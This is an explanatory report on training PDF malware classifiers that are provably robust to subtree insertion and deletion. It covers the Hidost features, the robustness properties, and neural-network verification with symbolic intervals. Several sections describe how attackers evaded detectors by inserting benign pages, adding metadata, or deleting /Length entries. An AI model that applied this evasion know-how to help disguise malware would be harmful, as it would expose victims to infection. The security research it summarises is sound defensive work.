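# Training PDF malware classifiers that are provably robust to subtree insertion and deletion

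## How PDF malware detectors read a file, and why accurate ones are evaded

A PDF malware classifier labels a Portable Document Format (PDF) file as benign or malicious. A malicious PDF exploits a flaw in the software that opens it, usually to run the attacker's code on the victim's computer. A growing number of attackers used the format from 2008. *Machine Learning and Security of Non-Executable Files* (Šrndić, 2017) gives several reasons why document formats suit them: people had learned to distrust executable files but not documents, the specifications run to thousands of pages and the software that implements them has regularly had flaws, and the formats leave plenty of room to hide things.

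Dynamic detection opens a PDF in a monitored environment and records what happens, while static detection examines only the file's contents. Static detection misses anything the file fetches only after it is opened, but it is orders of magnitude faster, and real-time network scanning needs that speed. In the early 2010s, researchers began using machine learning to train static classifiers on thousands of files already labeled benign or malicious.

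The best of these classifiers labelled more than 99% of test files correctly, but attackers could still evade them with trivial changes to a file. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried to make evasion harder in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, which they presented at a security conference in 2020. They trained a classifier for which one can prove, for individual malicious files, that certain kinds of change will not lead to a benign label. The changes that such a proof covers depend on how a program represents a PDF.

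### From file to tree

A PDF has four parts. The header gives the format and its version. The body holds the objects, such as numbers, strings, pages, images and scripts. The cross-reference table lists the position of every object in the file, and the trailer identifies the root object, where a program starts reading.

Most of a PDF's structure comes from objects called dictionaries, which are sets of key-value pairs. Each key is a name that begins with a slash. Each value can be any object, including another dictionary, or an indirect reference, which is the number of an object elsewhere in the file. Large content such as a script or the text of a page is usually stored in a stream, which is a dictionary followed by a sequence of bytes. The bytes are often compressed, and the dictionary specifies how to decode them.

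Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a small malicious file of four objects, which the rest of this report also uses as its example. Its root dictionary has three keys. /Type has the value /Catalog, which marks the object as the root. /Pages leads to a description of the document's only page. /OpenAction holds a dictionary that specifies what the PDF reader should do on opening the file. In that dictionary, /S gives the kind of action, JavaScript, and /JS refers to a compressed stream containing the exploit, which runs when the victim opens the document.

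References do not by themselves produce a tree. In the example two of the four objects refer to each other, and a program that followed every reference would go round in a circle. Šrndić and Laskov, in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, a paper of 2013, solved this with a breadth-first search. The program visits everything one step from the root, then everything two steps away, and so on, and it turns back whenever it meets an object for the second time. Every object therefore ends up at the end of its shortest path from the root. They also sorted the keys of each dictionary into a fixed order, so that files with the same logical structure always yield the same paths. That the shortest path is the most meaningful one was an assumption, and they had only their own experience to support it. For the example file the result is this PDF object tree:

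```
/Root
 ├─ /Type            (/Catalog)
 ├─ /Pages
 │   ├─ /Type        (/Pages)
 │   ├─ /Count       (1)
 │   └─ /Kids
 │       └─ /Type    (/Page)
 └─ /OpenAction
     ├─ /S           (/JavaScript)
     └─ /JS          (the exploit)
         ├─ /Filter  (/FlateDecode)
         └─ /Length  (1573)
```

A structural path is the sequence of keys from the root to an object, such as /Root/OpenAction/JS. A subtree is everything below one key directly under the root, so this file's subtrees are /Root/Type, /Root/Pages and /Root/OpenAction.

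### Paths and counts

A learning algorithm takes numbers, called features, as input, and the choice of features matters a good deal for what anyone can later prove. Šrndić and Laskov used the structural paths, recording 1 if a path was present in a file and 0 if it was absent. This worked slightly better than recording how often each path occurred. Their corpus of about 660,000 PDFs contained more than 9 million different paths, partly because the format lets authors invent key names. They kept the 6,087 paths that occurred in at least 1,000 files. Šrndić (2014) released software called Hidost for extracting such features, and Chen and colleagues also use that name for the original method.

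When Chen and colleagues ran the Hidost extractor on their own, much smaller collection, they got a list of 3,514 paths. The example file has eleven paths below the root. If all eleven are on the list, the whole document becomes a row of 3,514 digits, with eleven ones and the rest zeros. An attacker can rewrite the entire script inside /Root/OpenAction/JS without changing the row, because the features record only that a script is there, not what it does.

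Ignoring the script is partly a strength, because attackers can disguise JavaScript in many ways and the detector does not have to undo the disguise. In the 2013 laboratory test, Šrndić and Laskov trained two kinds of classifier on the paths, using 38,207 malicious files and about 90,000 benign ones. A decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about single features, reached an accuracy of 99.88% with a false-positive rate (FPR, the share of benign files classified as malicious) of 0.056%. A support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary that separates the two classes by the widest margin, reached 99.96% and 0.011%. The SVM missed 44 malicious files and raised ten false alarms. The paper's introduction gives an FPR of 0.0001%, but this does not fit the counts in its results and looks like a fraction printed as a percentage.

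The weakness appeared when the same researchers simulated ten weeks of ordinary use, retraining the classifier each week and testing it on the files that arrived next. One week's files included 1,842 malicious ones with different bytes but identical paths. The classifier therefore treated them as a single point, which lay just on the benign side of its boundary, and labelled them all benign. A second batch of 2,595 files had the same paths plus eleven more, eight of them strong signs of malice, and fell well on the malicious side.

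PDFrate, the other detector that attackers have studied closely, uses different features. Smutz and Stavrou (2012), in *Malicious PDF Detection using Metadata and Structural Features*, computed 202 features by searching the raw text of the file for patterns, with hardly any parsing. These include the number of font markers, JavaScript markers and characters in the author field, and the total number of pixels in all the images. Other features are ratios, positions or yes-or-no values. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, detected over 99% of malicious files with an FPR of 0.2% or less.

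PDFrate and Hidost are about equally accurate, but their features respond differently when an attacker inserts material into a file. If the attacker adds pages from a harmless document under /Root/Pages in the example file, each page raises PDFrate's page count, font count, pixel sum and file size. These values have no natural ceiling; Chen and colleagues note that the page count alone can reach the largest integer the program can store. With Hidost features, the same insertion can only change zeros to ones, and only for the 1,195 paths in their data that begin with /Root/Pages. The other 2,319 features stay the same however many pages are inserted.

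That ceiling does not prevent evasion, since 1,195 on/off features still allow an enormous number of combinations. But it limits the inputs that any insertion under /Root/Pages could produce, which makes it possible to determine how benign the file could be made to look in the worst case. If the classifier instead used a page count, which can be anything from one to several billion, any bound on its output would probably be too loose to be useful. Chen and colleagues chose Hidost features for this reason.

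### Why accuracy says little about an attacker

Accuracy and the FPR measure how a classifier performs on existing files. Most people who made the malware in a test set had no particular reason to make it look benign, but an attacker facing a deployed classifier does, and can keep changing a file until the classifier labels it benign.

How much an attacker must change a file to evade a classifier depends on what the classifier has learned. In the 2013 data, the paths that pointed most strongly to a benign file included /Root/Metadata and /Root/Pages/Count. Malicious files tended to lack metadata because attackers kept them small, and they often lacked other standard entries because attackers built them carelessly. These differences reflect attackers' habits. An exploit works just as well in a document that has metadata, so if a classifier relies on missing metadata, the attacker can easily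 add it. Šrndić and Laskov added one feature to a real malicious PDF, and their own decision tree, which had scored 99.88%, classified it as benign. They advised against using decision trees for any security purpose.

Smutz and Stavrou, who designed PDFrate, found a similar dependence in an earlier technical report that used 135 features, *Malicious PDF Detection Using Metadata and Structural Features* (2012). When they replaced the font count of malicious files with values typical of benign ones, the error rate rose from 0.12% to 13.6%. Replacing six features raised it to 23.3%. They changed the feature values rather than the files, so some of the altered examples may not correspond to any possible PDF. They also proposed adding some of these disguised examples to the training data, which worked well against the same disguise.

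Two years later, Šrndić and Laskov showed in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* that real files could be changed to evade PDFrate. They took 100 malicious PDFs and added content that PDF readers ignore but PDFrate's pattern search picks up. This let them set about a sixth of the features freely and increase, but not decrease, another sixth. The online version of PDFrate had scored the originals at almost 100% likely to be malicious. After the additions, the median score was about 33%, or about 28% when the attackers also knew the type of classifier and had its training data. They then rebuilt the proposed remedy and found that it worked only when the attack matched the disguised examples in the training data. Accuracy fell below 10% against any other attack.

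Attackers can also evade detectors by deleting parts of a file. Many PDF readers can decode a stream without a correct /Length entry, so malware authors can leave the entry out. In the example file, this changes one path feature from one to zero and leaves the exploit intact. By 2016, Xu and colleagues had automated these attacks with a genetic search that inserts, deletes and replaces objects, and had evaded both PDFrate and Hidost. Commercial scanners were evaded too. The slides for a 2020 talk by Chen, Wang and colleagues show a PDF that got past Gmail's classifier and remained malicious after the insertion of 12,188 objects under /Root/Pages.

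### Bounded attackers, and two ways to measure robustness

An unbounded attacker, who may edit the file in any way, can always evade a classifier of this kind, as Chen and colleagues say in the same slides. A bounded attacker may make only the edits that a robustness property specifies, such as inserting anything under one key of the root. The property restricts only the edits, so a bounded attacker may still know all the classifier's weights and training data, and may use any strategy, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

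Two metrics measure robustness against a bounded attacker. Estimated robust accuracy (ERA) is the share of malicious test files that a particular attack fails to get past the classifier. Verified robust accuracy (VRA) is the share for which a calculation proves that no permitted edit could produce a benign label.

Suppose a test set holds 100 malicious files, of which ten evade detection under attack and 80 are proven robust. The ERA is 90% and the VRA is 80%. The true figure lies between them, because a stronger attack might get some of the other ten files through and a more precise calculation might prove some of them robust. ERA is an upper bound on robustness within the limits the attack respects, and VRA is a lower bound. Chen and colleagues also report ERA for unbounded attackers, but with no accompanying proof, so it measures only how the classifier performed against the attacks they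 tried.

An ERA can be very misleading, as happened with Hidost. Besides the decision tree, Šrndić and Laskov tested a nonlinear SVM against what they considered the strongest possible mimicry. They took the file that the SVM had most confidently classified as benign and copied all its features into each of 5,000 malicious test files. The SVM missed 28 of the 5,000 before the attack and 30 after it, which is an ERA of 99.4% in the terms used here. They concluded that such classifiers were almost immune to this kind of attack, though they couldn't explain why mathematically.

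The explanation was a programming error, which the same researchers discovered some three years later. Their code had copied the features of the most benign-looking malicious file, so they had been disguising malware as other malware. When they corrected the error and repeated the attack on the same classifier, accuracy dropped to 50%, which is no better than guessing on a test set of half malicious and half benign files. They retracted the original result. A proof of robustness can also contain mistakes, but a correct proof does not depend on how well anyone carried out an attack.

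### What the 2020 paper set out to do

Chen and colleagues aimed to make evasion harder, not to stop every attacker. An evasion attack is a search in which the attacker starts with working malware and makes one small change after another until the classifier labels it benign. In a PDF, those changes are insertions and deletions in the object tree. If a classifier provably withstands the simplest of them, the search should take longer, even for an attacker whose changes are unrestricted. Chen and colleagues therefore defined robustness properties for insertion and deletion within subtrees, trained neural networks on Hidost features to satisfy them, and tested whether unbounded attackers had to work harder. They also had to avoid the large number of false alarms that others had seen after retraining malware classifiers on evasive examples. They used about 13,000 PDFs for training and 6,000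 for testing from Contagio, a public malware collection, which was a small fraction of what Šrndić and Laskov had used in 2013.

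## Writing the robustness property over the PDF tree

A robustness property defines a set of variants that an attacker may make from a malicious file and requires the classifier to label them all malicious. The set includes the unedited file, so a file that the classifier already misses fails every property.

Choosing the set is hard because it must be large enough that attackers can't easily create variants outside it, but not so large that it includes variants that look like ordinary documents. A classifier that labels those malicious will raise false alarms. Chen and colleagues regard a low false positive rate as crucial because most scanned files are benign, so even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. To limit the set, they needed a way to measure the distance between a malicious file and its variants.

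### Why they did not count features

Work on robust image classifiers usually limits how much the input numbers may change, for instance by letting every pixel change by up to a tenth of its range. The natural equivalent for Hidost features would be a limit on how many of the 3,514 digits may change.

No single limit on the number of changed features works well. In Chen and colleagues' data, editing /Root/Metadata changes at most four features, while editing /Root/Pages can change up to 1,195. Each edit affects only one region of the document, and the two are about equally hard for an attacker. A limit of four would cover any change to the metadata but not the insertion of benign pages, one of the simplest evasions known.

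A limit of 1,195 would cover the pages, but it would also let the attacker change any 1,195 features in the row. The attacker could change all eleven ones in the example file's row to zero and 1,184 zeros to one, and so reproduce the row of any benign file with up to 1,184 of the listed paths. A classifier that satisfied the property would have to label all those benign files malicious.

Another reason, according to Chen and colleagues, is that a count of changed features ignores PDF syntax. Four changed features could be a new metadata entry or four objects whose parents do not exist.

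They therefore measured distance by counting the subtrees that were edited, so any edit confined to /Root/Metadata or to /Root/Pages is a distance of one. Subtrees vary greatly in size, however. /Root/Pages accounts for about a third of all the features, and an attacker can insert thousands of objects there while staying within distance one. Adding an empty metadata entry and an empty set of viewer preferences is a distance of two, because it edits two subtrees, even though it may change only two features.

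### The subtree distance

The subtree distance between two PDFs is the number of subtrees directly under the root that differ between them, regardless of the subtrees' height or how many objects they contain.

Chen and colleagues also express this in set notation, and the notation needs care. In their explanation, they take the union of the two files' subtrees, remove the intersection and count what is left. One text copy of the preprint has a shorter formula that subtracts only the original file's subtrees, perhaps because a term was lost in copying. Neither version gives the distances that the paper goes on to use, as a few edits to the example file show:

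| Edit to the example file | Union minus the original's subtrees | Union minus the intersection | Root keys at which the trees differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert pages under /Root/Pages | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Add a /Root/Metadata subtree | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete /Length inside /Root/OpenAction | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Delete the whole of /Root/OpenAction | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The shorter formula counts only subtrees that are new in the variant. Deleting a subtree creates nothing new, so an attacker could delete every subtree at a distance of zero. Removing the intersection fixes that but counts an altered subtree twice, once in its old form and once in its new one. Inserting pages into the example file would then have a distance of two, but according to the paper, the distance for this operation never exceeds one.

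The slides for the 2020 talk make the intention clear. There Chen and colleagues describe distance one as arbitrary changes in one of the N subtrees under the root. A formula that matches this counts root keys:

```
d(x, x′) = the number of keys k for which T_k(x) ≠ T_k(x′)
```

Here T_k(x) is the subtree of file x under key k, and is empty if the file has no such key. The notation problem does not affect the experiments, which use ranges of feature values for chosen subtrees.

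N is 42 in this work because the 3,514 paths fall under 42 different root keys. Chen and colleagues kept every distinct path in their training files, so a different dataset would give a different list of paths and possibly a different N. If an attacker adds material under a forty-third key, no feature represents it, and the file's feature vector normally stays the same.

### Five properties

Chen and colleagues defined five properties, which differ in the kind of edit and in the number of subtrees:

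- **Property A** lets the attacker delete anything within one subtree that the file already has.
- **Property B** lets the attacker insert anything within one of the 42 subtrees, whether or not the file already has it.
- **Property C** lets the attacker delete anything within two subtrees.
- **Property D** lets the attacker insert anything within 41 of the 42 subtrees.
- **Property E** lets the attacker insert anything within all 42.

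The attacker chooses the subtrees, and the classifier must be robust to every choice. Deletion can be partial, so if a file's /Root/Metadata holds /Length and /Type, property A covers the loss of either entry, both, or the whole subtree. In the example file, property A lets the attacker choose /Root/Type, /Root/Pages or /Root/OpenAction. Chen, Wang and colleagues note in their conference poster, *Certified Robustness Properties for Security Classifiers*, that property C also gives three choices, since three subtrees make three pairs.

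Some of the properties imply others. An attacker who is allowed to delete within two subtrees can choose to delete within only one, so a file that is robust under C is also robust under A. Similarly, E implies D, and D implies B. The verified scores are consistent with this. For example, the ordinary network scores higher on A than on C.

Robustness to deletion does not imply robustness to insertion, or the reverse, and a classifier with both properties may still fail when the two kinds of edit are combined. Suppose a classifier labels a file benign exactly when the file lacks a path p and has a path q. A malicious file with p and without q is still labeled malicious after any deletion, because q is still missing, and after any insertion, because p is still there. But if an attacker deletes p and inserts q, the classifier labels the file benign.

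Chen and colleagues left out replacement because many replacements are combinations of insertions and deletions. But proofs of robustness to insertion and to deletion do not combine into a proof of robustness to replacement, even when p and q lie in the same subtree. The slides' description of distance one covers such a replacement, but properties A and B do not, even together.

### How the properties conflict with benign files

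Larger sets of variants make false positives more likely, and for some benign files the definitions make them unavoidable. If a benign file contains every path in some malicious file, plus others, an attacker could turn the malicious file's row into the benign file's row by insertions alone. Any classifier that satisfies property E for the malicious file must therefore label the benign file malicious, regardless of training.

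For the example file, this applies to every benign document that has a page, a compressed script that runs on opening, and the usual entries for type and page count, because such a document contains all eleven paths. Property B forces the same error only if all the benign document's additional paths lie in one subtree, which is much less likely unless the document is simple.

Property A can also conflict with labeling benign documents correctly. One permitted deletion removes the entire /Root/OpenAction subtree, including the exploit, from the example file. The six remaining paths describe a plain one-page document, which the classifier must still label malicious. A benign document with exactly those six paths would therefore be a false positive. Most benign documents have many more paths, such as those for fonts and metadata, so this conflict may be rare in practice.

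Property C allows two such deletions, which can remove more of the file. Chen and colleagues accept that their sets include harmless files, as long as the FPR on benign PDFs does not rise. They expected small distances to keep the FPR low, and found that it was higher at distance two than at distance one.

### Why the properties cover only malicious files

All five properties start from a malicious file. Attackers want malware to pass as benign and have much less to gain from making a benign document look malicious.

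Extending Property B to benign files would also force the classifier to miss some malware. The property would require a benign file to keep its benign label after any insertion within one subtree, but inserting a script under /Root/OpenAction can turn a harmless document into malware.

An earlier approach by Incer and colleagues constrained both classes, using what Chen and colleagues call the monotonic property. If every feature of file x′ is at least as large as the same feature of file x, the classifier must score x′ at least as malicious as x. Adding anything to any file can therefore never lower its maliciousness score. This rules out evasion by insertion, since a monotonic classifier satisfies property E for every malicious file it detects. But the classifier can no longer treat the presence of any feature as evidence that a file is benign. In Incer and colleagues' work on executable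 files, this restriction lowered the detection rate on later files by 13%.

Property E is weaker because it applies only to additions to malicious files. The classifier may still treat the same additions as evidence that other files are benign. Chen and colleagues included the property to compare their networks with monotonic classifiers.

### From edits to ranges of input

To prove a property, one has to express it in terms of the network's inputs. Hidost features make this fairly simple because the paths of each subtree occupy consecutive positions in the input vector. Every position outside the chosen subtrees keeps its value. Inside them, an insertion can only change a value from 0 to 1, so the range runs from the current value to 1. A deletion can only change a value from 1 to 0, so the range runs from 0 to the current value.

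The table applies this rule to the example file, on the assumption that all eleven of its paths are on the list:

| Features | Value in the file | Deletion within /Root/OpenAction (A) | Insertion within /Root/Pages (B) | Insertion anywhere (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| /Root/Type | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The 5 paths present under /Root/Pages | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The 1,190 paths absent under /Root/Pages | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
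| The 5 paths present under /Root/OpenAction | 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All other paths | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

The deletion in the third column lets five features each be 0 or 1, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations, few enough for a computer to try them all. One of these is the familiar evasion that removes only /Length.

The insertion in the fourth column frees 1,190 features and gives 2¹¹⁹⁰ combinations, a 359-digit number. No computer can try them all, so the proof has to bound the network's output over the whole range at once. Insertion within /Root/Metadata, which the example file lacks, frees only four features. Property E frees 3,503, which is every feature in the row except the eleven whose value is 1.

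Property B needs a separate set of ranges, which Chen and colleagues call an interval, for each subtree the attacker might choose. A single interval covering all 42 choices would let the features of every subtree vary at once, which is property E. A file satisfies B only if the classifier is robust on all 42 intervals. The example file has three intervals for A, 42 for B, three for C, 42 for D and one for E.

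The same arithmetic accounts for most of the totals that Chen and colleagues report:

| Property | Intervals from 6,867 training files | Intervals from 3,416 test files | How the number arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30,655 | 15,672 | One for each subtree in each file |
| B | 288,414 | 143,472 | 42 for each file |
| C | 62,445 | 33,711 | One for each pair of subtrees in each file |
| D | 288,414 | 143,472 | 42 for each file, each leaving out one subtree |
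| E | 6,867 | 3,416 | One for each file |

The figures for B, D and E are exact multiples of the number of files. The figures for A imply that the average malicious training file has about 4.5 of the 42 possible subtrees, so many more can usually be inserted. If every file had 4.5 subtrees, C would have about eight intervals per file. The actual average is 9.1, which is plausible because files with many subtrees contribute far more pairs than files with few.

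Chen and colleagues could parse only 6,867 of the dataset's 6,896 malicious training PDFs and 3,416 of its 3,448 malicious test PDFs. The verified scores therefore do not cover the remaining 32 test files, about 1% of the malicious ones.

Writing properties D and E as intervals shows that they are closer than their definitions suggest. One of D's 42 intervals leaves out /Root/Type. The example file already has that entry, with nothing beneath it, so an insertion there would change nothing. If the feature list has no other path under /Root/Type, this interval is identical to E's single interval, and the example file satisfies D only if it satisfies E. The same holds for any file with a /Root/Type entry, which the PDF standard requires.

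### Ranges that include too much

The ranges contain many rows that no working malware could produce. Of the 32 combinations for deletion within /Root/OpenAction, only eleven describe a possible tree. The other 21 each include a child without its parent, such as /Root/OpenAction/JS/Filter without /Root/OpenAction/JS.

Most of the eleven are harmless as well. The exploit needs the action, its type, the script and the /Filter entry that specifies how to decompress it, so only the original file and the variant without /Length still work. The ranges also include fractions, although a path is either present in a file or absent. Insertions raise the same problem. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an attacker adds a script under /Root/Names without the accompanying /S entry, so the script cannot run.

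The extra rows don't weaken a proof, because if no row in the range is labeled benign, then no working malware in the range is either. But they can make a proof fail, since a file may be safe against every edit an attacker could really make and still count as unproven because the network labels some impossible row benign. They can also do harm in training, where the network learns to label them malicious. This uses some of its capacity and may push the decision boundary towards real benign files.

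### Edits that the ranges may miss

The opposite error would be more serious. If a permitted edit to a real file could produce a row outside the range, the proof would not apply to the edited file. Hidost's extraction rules suggest this can happen when an object is reachable by two routes, but this is an inference, not an experimental finding.

Suppose the script in the example file had a second reference at /Root/Names/JavaScript/Names/JS. Hidost keeps only the shortest route to each object. The route through /Root/OpenAction takes two steps and the one through /Root/Names takes four, so Hidost records the script's /Filter and /Length entries only under /Root/OpenAction.

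Now suppose the attacker deletes the /Root/OpenAction subtree. The script object survives because it is still referenced elsewhere, and Hidost reaches it through /Root/Names. The /Filter and /Length paths there change from 0 to 1 if they are on the feature list. Property A's interval for /Root/OpenAction keeps every feature under /Root/Names at its old value, so the new row lies outside it. Property C, the other deletion property, does not cover the row either, because no deletion interval allows a feature to increase.

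Inserting a reference can change features from 1 to 0 in a subtree that the attacker has not touched. This happens when the reference gives an existing object a shorter route from the root, because the paths beneath the object's old position disappear from the row. Even property E does not cover this, since it allows features to rise anywhere but never to fall. The new route might also run through a root key that is not among the 42, in which case no new paths would replace the old ones.

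Chen and colleagues were aware of shared objects. They write that when their parser deletes a subtree, it removes the paths in it and any object with no remaining references, while an object that other nodes refer to survives "along with the other paths". Under the shortest-path rule, however, those other paths were 0 before the deletion and can become 1 after it. The intervals don't allow for this change because, as Chen and colleagues describe them, each bounds only the chosen subtree's own run of positions. The problem would not arise if the features recorded every path to an object, since the other paths would be 1 both before and after the deletion.

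They also extracted the features with Hidost but read and edited the files with a modified version of a parser called pdfrw. The two programs could parse a malformed PDF into different structures, and malicious PDFs are often malformed.

The proofs remain correct as statements about trees and rows. The variant in the first example differs from the original at two root keys, so its subtree distance is two and property A does not cover it. But the proofs do not establish the everyday reading of the property, that no deletion within one part of the file can make it look benign. Attackers may not be able to exploit this difference, since the paths that reappear under /Root/Names may themselves be signs of malice, and the classifier may still label the file correctly.

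How often the problem arises depends on how many malicious files share objects between subtrees. One could measure this by making the permitted edits in actual files, running Hidost again and counting the rows that fall outside their intervals. Widening the interval for each affected file could fix the problem, if every feature that a shared object could add or remove in another subtree were allowed to vary. The wider intervals would be harder to verify and would include more rows that resemble benign files.

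## Bounding the network's output with symbolic intervals

A property written as ranges of input can be proved with arithmetic. The classifier computes a malicious score and a benign score from a file's row of features, and labels the file malicious if the malicious score is higher. Proving the property for a file means showing that the malicious score stays higher for every row in the ranges.

Chen and colleagues used a small neural network for this. The 3,514 features feed a layer of 200 neurons, these feed a second layer of 200, and the second layer feeds the two scores, which makes about 743,000 weights in all. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A final step called softmax converts the two scores into probabilities.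 It never changes which of them is larger, so a proof can ignore it and work with the margin between the scores:

```
margin(x) = malicious score(x) − benign score(x)
```

If L is a lower bound on the margin over the range and L is above zero, the property holds for that range. Property B needs a separate L above zero for each of a file's 42 intervals.

### Soundness

L can be lower than the true minimum. The method is sound as long as the outputs it calculates include every output the network can produce for the permitted inputs, because L then never exceeds the true minimum. If a sound L is above zero, the true minimum is too, which proves that the classifier is robust for those inputs.

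An L of zero or less is inconclusive. The network may label some row in the range benign, or the true minimum may be positive, with L well below it. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki et al., 2026) calls robust inputs that fail for the second reason false negatives. A sound bound rules out the opposite error, certifying an input that isn't robust.

Complete verifiers always reach a yes or a no given enough time, but that time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Incomplete verifiers are faster but sometimes return no answer. A VRA therefore depends on the verifier as well as on the network. In a test by Maleki and colleagues on a network that reads handwritten digits, a fast incomplete verifier certified 14% of the inputs and a slower one certified 22%. Together they certified 36% when the slower one was run on the inputs that the fast one had failed to certify, while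 the upper bound on the network's robust accuracy was 48%. Part of the reason was that neither verifier used quite the same bound as the network's training.

Chen and colleagues verified their robust networks with the same kind of bound they had used to train them, so the bound suits those networks. A network trained another way may have a low VRA partly because the bound is loose for it.

### Keeping the symbols

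The simplest sound method is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number in the network with its lowest and highest possible values. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their low ends to the sum of their high ends. Multiplying by a negative weight swaps the ends, and a ReLU turns a negative end into zero. Applying these rules layer by layer gives a range for the margin.

A toy network shows what goes wrong. Take a malicious file that lacks metadata, and let x3 and x4 be two features that an insertion can raise from 0 to 1, such as /Root/Metadata/Length and /Root/Metadata/Type. The property fixes the file's other features. Suppose the margin is h1 − h2, where

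```
h1 = ReLU(1 + x3 + x4)
h2 = ReLU(x3 + x4)
```

and the 1 in h1 is the contribution of the fixed features. With plain intervals, h1 lies between 1 and 3 and h2 between 0 and 2. The margin therefore lies between 1 − 2 = −1 and 3 − 0 = 3, which proves nothing.

But the margin can never be −1, because h1 is 1 only when both features are 0, and h2 is 2 only when both are 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as if they had separate inputs, which is called the dependency problem.

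Symbolic intervals fix this by carrying the formulas through the network and substituting numbers only at the end. Since 1 + x3 + x4 is at least 1, the first ReLU leaves it unchanged, and h1 equals 1 + x3 + x4. The second ReLU also leaves its input unchanged, because x3 + x4 is never negative. Subtracting the second formula from the first gives exactly 1, so the file is still classified as malicious whatever the attacker inserts.

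*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) implemented this idea in a program called ReluVal. Two of its authors, Shiqi Wang and Suman Jana, later worked on the PDF classifier. Earlier verifiers used logical solvers, which made them very slow. ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, one of the best of these, and in four hours it proved a property that Reluplex had not settled in five days. Using symbolic intervals instead of plain ones reduced the error in the output bounds by 85.67%.

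Much of that testing used networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has 300 neurons but only five inputs, so these figures are weak evidence about a classifier with thousands of inputs.

In the PDF classifier, the first layer causes no difficulty, because the sum entering each neuron is an exact linear formula in the features. For an insertion, its extremes are

```
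lowest sum  = sum for the unedited file + all negative weights on features that can rise
highest sum = sum for the unedited file + all positive weights on features that can rise
```

An insertion under /Root/Pages in the example file can raise up to 1,190 features. The attacker reaches the lowest sum by inserting exactly the paths with negative weights, so the bound is as tight as the input range allows. The ReLU's effect on this sum is harder to describe.

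### Neurons that may be on or off

The sum entering a neuron ranges from l to u. If l is zero or more, the ReLU passes the formula on unchanged. If u is zero or less, the output is zero. The calculation stays exact in both cases.

If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is off for some rows in the range and on for others, so no single linear formula describes its output. ReluVal then replaced the formula with the interval from 0 to u, which brings back the dependency problem. This is likely to happen often in the PDF classifier, since a neuron with 1,190 free inputs will usually have many positive and many negative weights.

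Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) dealt with such neurons better in a second program, Neurify, which they described in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*. They enclosed the ReLU between two parallel lines. With z as the sum entering the neuron,

```
lower line = u/(u − l) · z
upper line = u/(u − l) · (z − l)
```

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line has the same slope but passes through the origin. The vertical distance between them is −ul/(u − l), so neither line is further than that from the true output. With ReluVal's constants, the error could be as large as u. For a neuron whose sum ranges from −1 to 1, the worst error falls from 1 to 0.5. The lines also keep the formula in terms of the original features, so terms can still cancel in later layers.

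Chen and colleagues used this linear relaxation. After the first layer, each neuron has a lower and an upper formula. The lower bound for a neuron in the next layer uses the lower formula where the connecting weight is positive and the upper formula where it is negative. Applying the same rule to the two scores gives a linear formula that never exceeds the margin. For an insertion, setting each free feature to 1 if its coefficient is negative and to 0 otherwise minimizes this formula. The calculation takes one pass through the network with no search, so it is fast enough to supply the robust loss during training.

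Another toy margin shows what the relaxation costs. Let s = x3 + x4, which runs from 0 to 2, and let

```
margin = 0.4 − 0.2s + ReLU(s − 1)
```

The margin is 0.4 when s is 0, falls to 0.2 when s is 1, and rises to 1 when s is 2. Its true minimum is 0.2, so the file is safe. The input to the ReLU ranges from −1 to 1, so the bounding lines have a slope of 1/2. Replacing the ReLU with the lower line, (s − 1)/2, changes the margin to −0.1 + 0.3s. This expression has a minimum of −0.1, at s = 0, so the proof fails.

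ReluVal's constants would do slightly better here. If the ReLU's output is at least 0, the margin is at least 0.4 − 0.2s, whose minimum is 0. That still isn't above zero, but it is closer than −0.1. For a slightly different margin the order is reversed:

| Lower limit placed on ReLU(s − 1) | Bound on 0.4 − 0.2s + ReLU(s − 1) | Bound on 0.7 − 0.5s + ReLU(s − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The constant 0, as in ReluVal | 0 | −0.3 |
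| A line of slope 1/2, as in Neurify | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| True minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Wang and colleagues proved that their parallel lines have the smallest possible worst-case error for a single neuron. Other lines can be better for some margins, because the best choice depends on what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output. On average, the parallel lines removed 59.64% more of the error than ReluVal's method.

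Even so, the bounds can remain wide. One network that Wang and colleagues tested takes images of digits as input and has two hidden layers of 512 neurons, much like a larger version of the PDF classifier. Plain intervals gave its outputs an average range of 1,271, and the relaxation reduced this to 624. Such loose bounds are one reason people train networks specifically to be easy to verify.

### Splitting the range

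When a bound fails, one can split the range and bound each part separately. In the toy example, the attacker either inserts the path for x3 or does not. If x3 is 0, then s is at most 1, the ReLU is off, and the margin is 0.4 − 0.2s, with a minimum of 0.2. If x3 is 1, then s is at least 1, the ReLU is on, and the margin is −0.6 + 0.8s, again with a minimum of 0.2. Neither case needs the relaxation, and together they give the true minimum and prove the file safe.

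ReluVal also split inputs, but by cutting each range in half, which suits quantities such as distance and speed. Cutting x3 at 0.5 and applying the parallel lines gives a bound of about 0.07 for the lower half and −0.03 for the upper half, so the upper half needs another cut. To limit the number of cuts, ReluVal started with the input that most influenced the output. If the output only rose or only fell as an input increased, ReluVal checked just the two ends of that input's range.

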